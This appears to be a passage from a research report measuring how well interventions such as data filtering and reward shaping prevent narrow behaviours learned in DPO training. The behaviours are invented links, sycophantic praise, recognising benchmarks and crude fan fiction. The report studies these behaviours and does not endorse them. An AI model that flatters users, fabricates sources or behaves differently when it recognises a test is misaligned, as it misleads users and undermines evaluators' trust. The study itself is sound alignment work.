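The four narrow behaviours the researchers had forecast in Dolci were much harder to prevent. For each behaviour, the table compares ordinary DPO with the most successful intervention.

| Behaviour | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | Best intervention | Share of the increase prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented links | 37 | 412 | 354 | 15% |
| Praise for physics questions, from 1 to 7 | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 | 44% |
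| Recognising benchmarks | 8% | 25% | 23% | 12% |
| Crude fan fiction, average score | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 | 7% |

Only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. Such failures have three possible explanations: the intervention targeted the wrong feature, the model had a second route to the same behaviour, or the tool was too imprecise to block the behaviour without damaging other behaviours. Each calls for a different response, and the details of these experiments help distinguish them.

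For invented links, the best intervention was to remove all 9,732 pairs whose chosen response contained a link. It mostly failed, and a badly chosen feature can't explain why, because the filter searches for web addresses and uses no features. The remaining pairs must have taught the model to invent links in some other way, perhaps by rewarding answers that look detailed and authoritative. Reward shaping along a direction for the behaviour left between 399 and 429 invented links, depending on its strength. That result is harder to interpret, because it would occur if the direction were wrong or if the model also learned the behaviour in another way.

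The fan fiction seems to have had a second source. The researchers found a much larger group of similar stories in the supervised data, so the model had already learned the genre before DPO. Other preference pairs that reward creative writing or compliance could then have strengthened it.

The flattery in physics responses looks more like a problem with the tool. Praise fell from 2.17 at the weakest reward shaping to 1.80 at the strongest, so the direction was probably related to the behaviour. The researchers found few clearly sycophantic responses in Dolci outside physics, which left little for the method to work on. When they tried to reduce sycophancy in general, very strong shaping lowered the model's accuracy but barely changed its sycophancy.

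A developer could separate the three explanations more directly with two measurements. Steering the original model along the feature shows whether the feature affects the behaviour. If it doesn't, it is probably the wrong feature. Measuring the feature's activation after the blocked training run shows whether the block kept it low. If it stayed low and the behaviour still appeared, the model learned the behaviour by another route, as it did under BLOCK-EM. If the activation rose anyway, the block was too weak. If a stronger block harms other abilities, the tool is too imprecise.

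Reward shaping can sometimes change narrow behaviours. Bhalla and colleagues used it to make a model more poetic, but applied it only to about 6,400 preference pairs that contained creative writing, or 2.4% of Dolci. The model's stories and poems scored higher on a creative-writing benchmark, and its other answers hardly changed. The researchers were strengthening a trait they could easily represent with a direction, which is probably easier than preventing a trait that many unrelated pairs reward.
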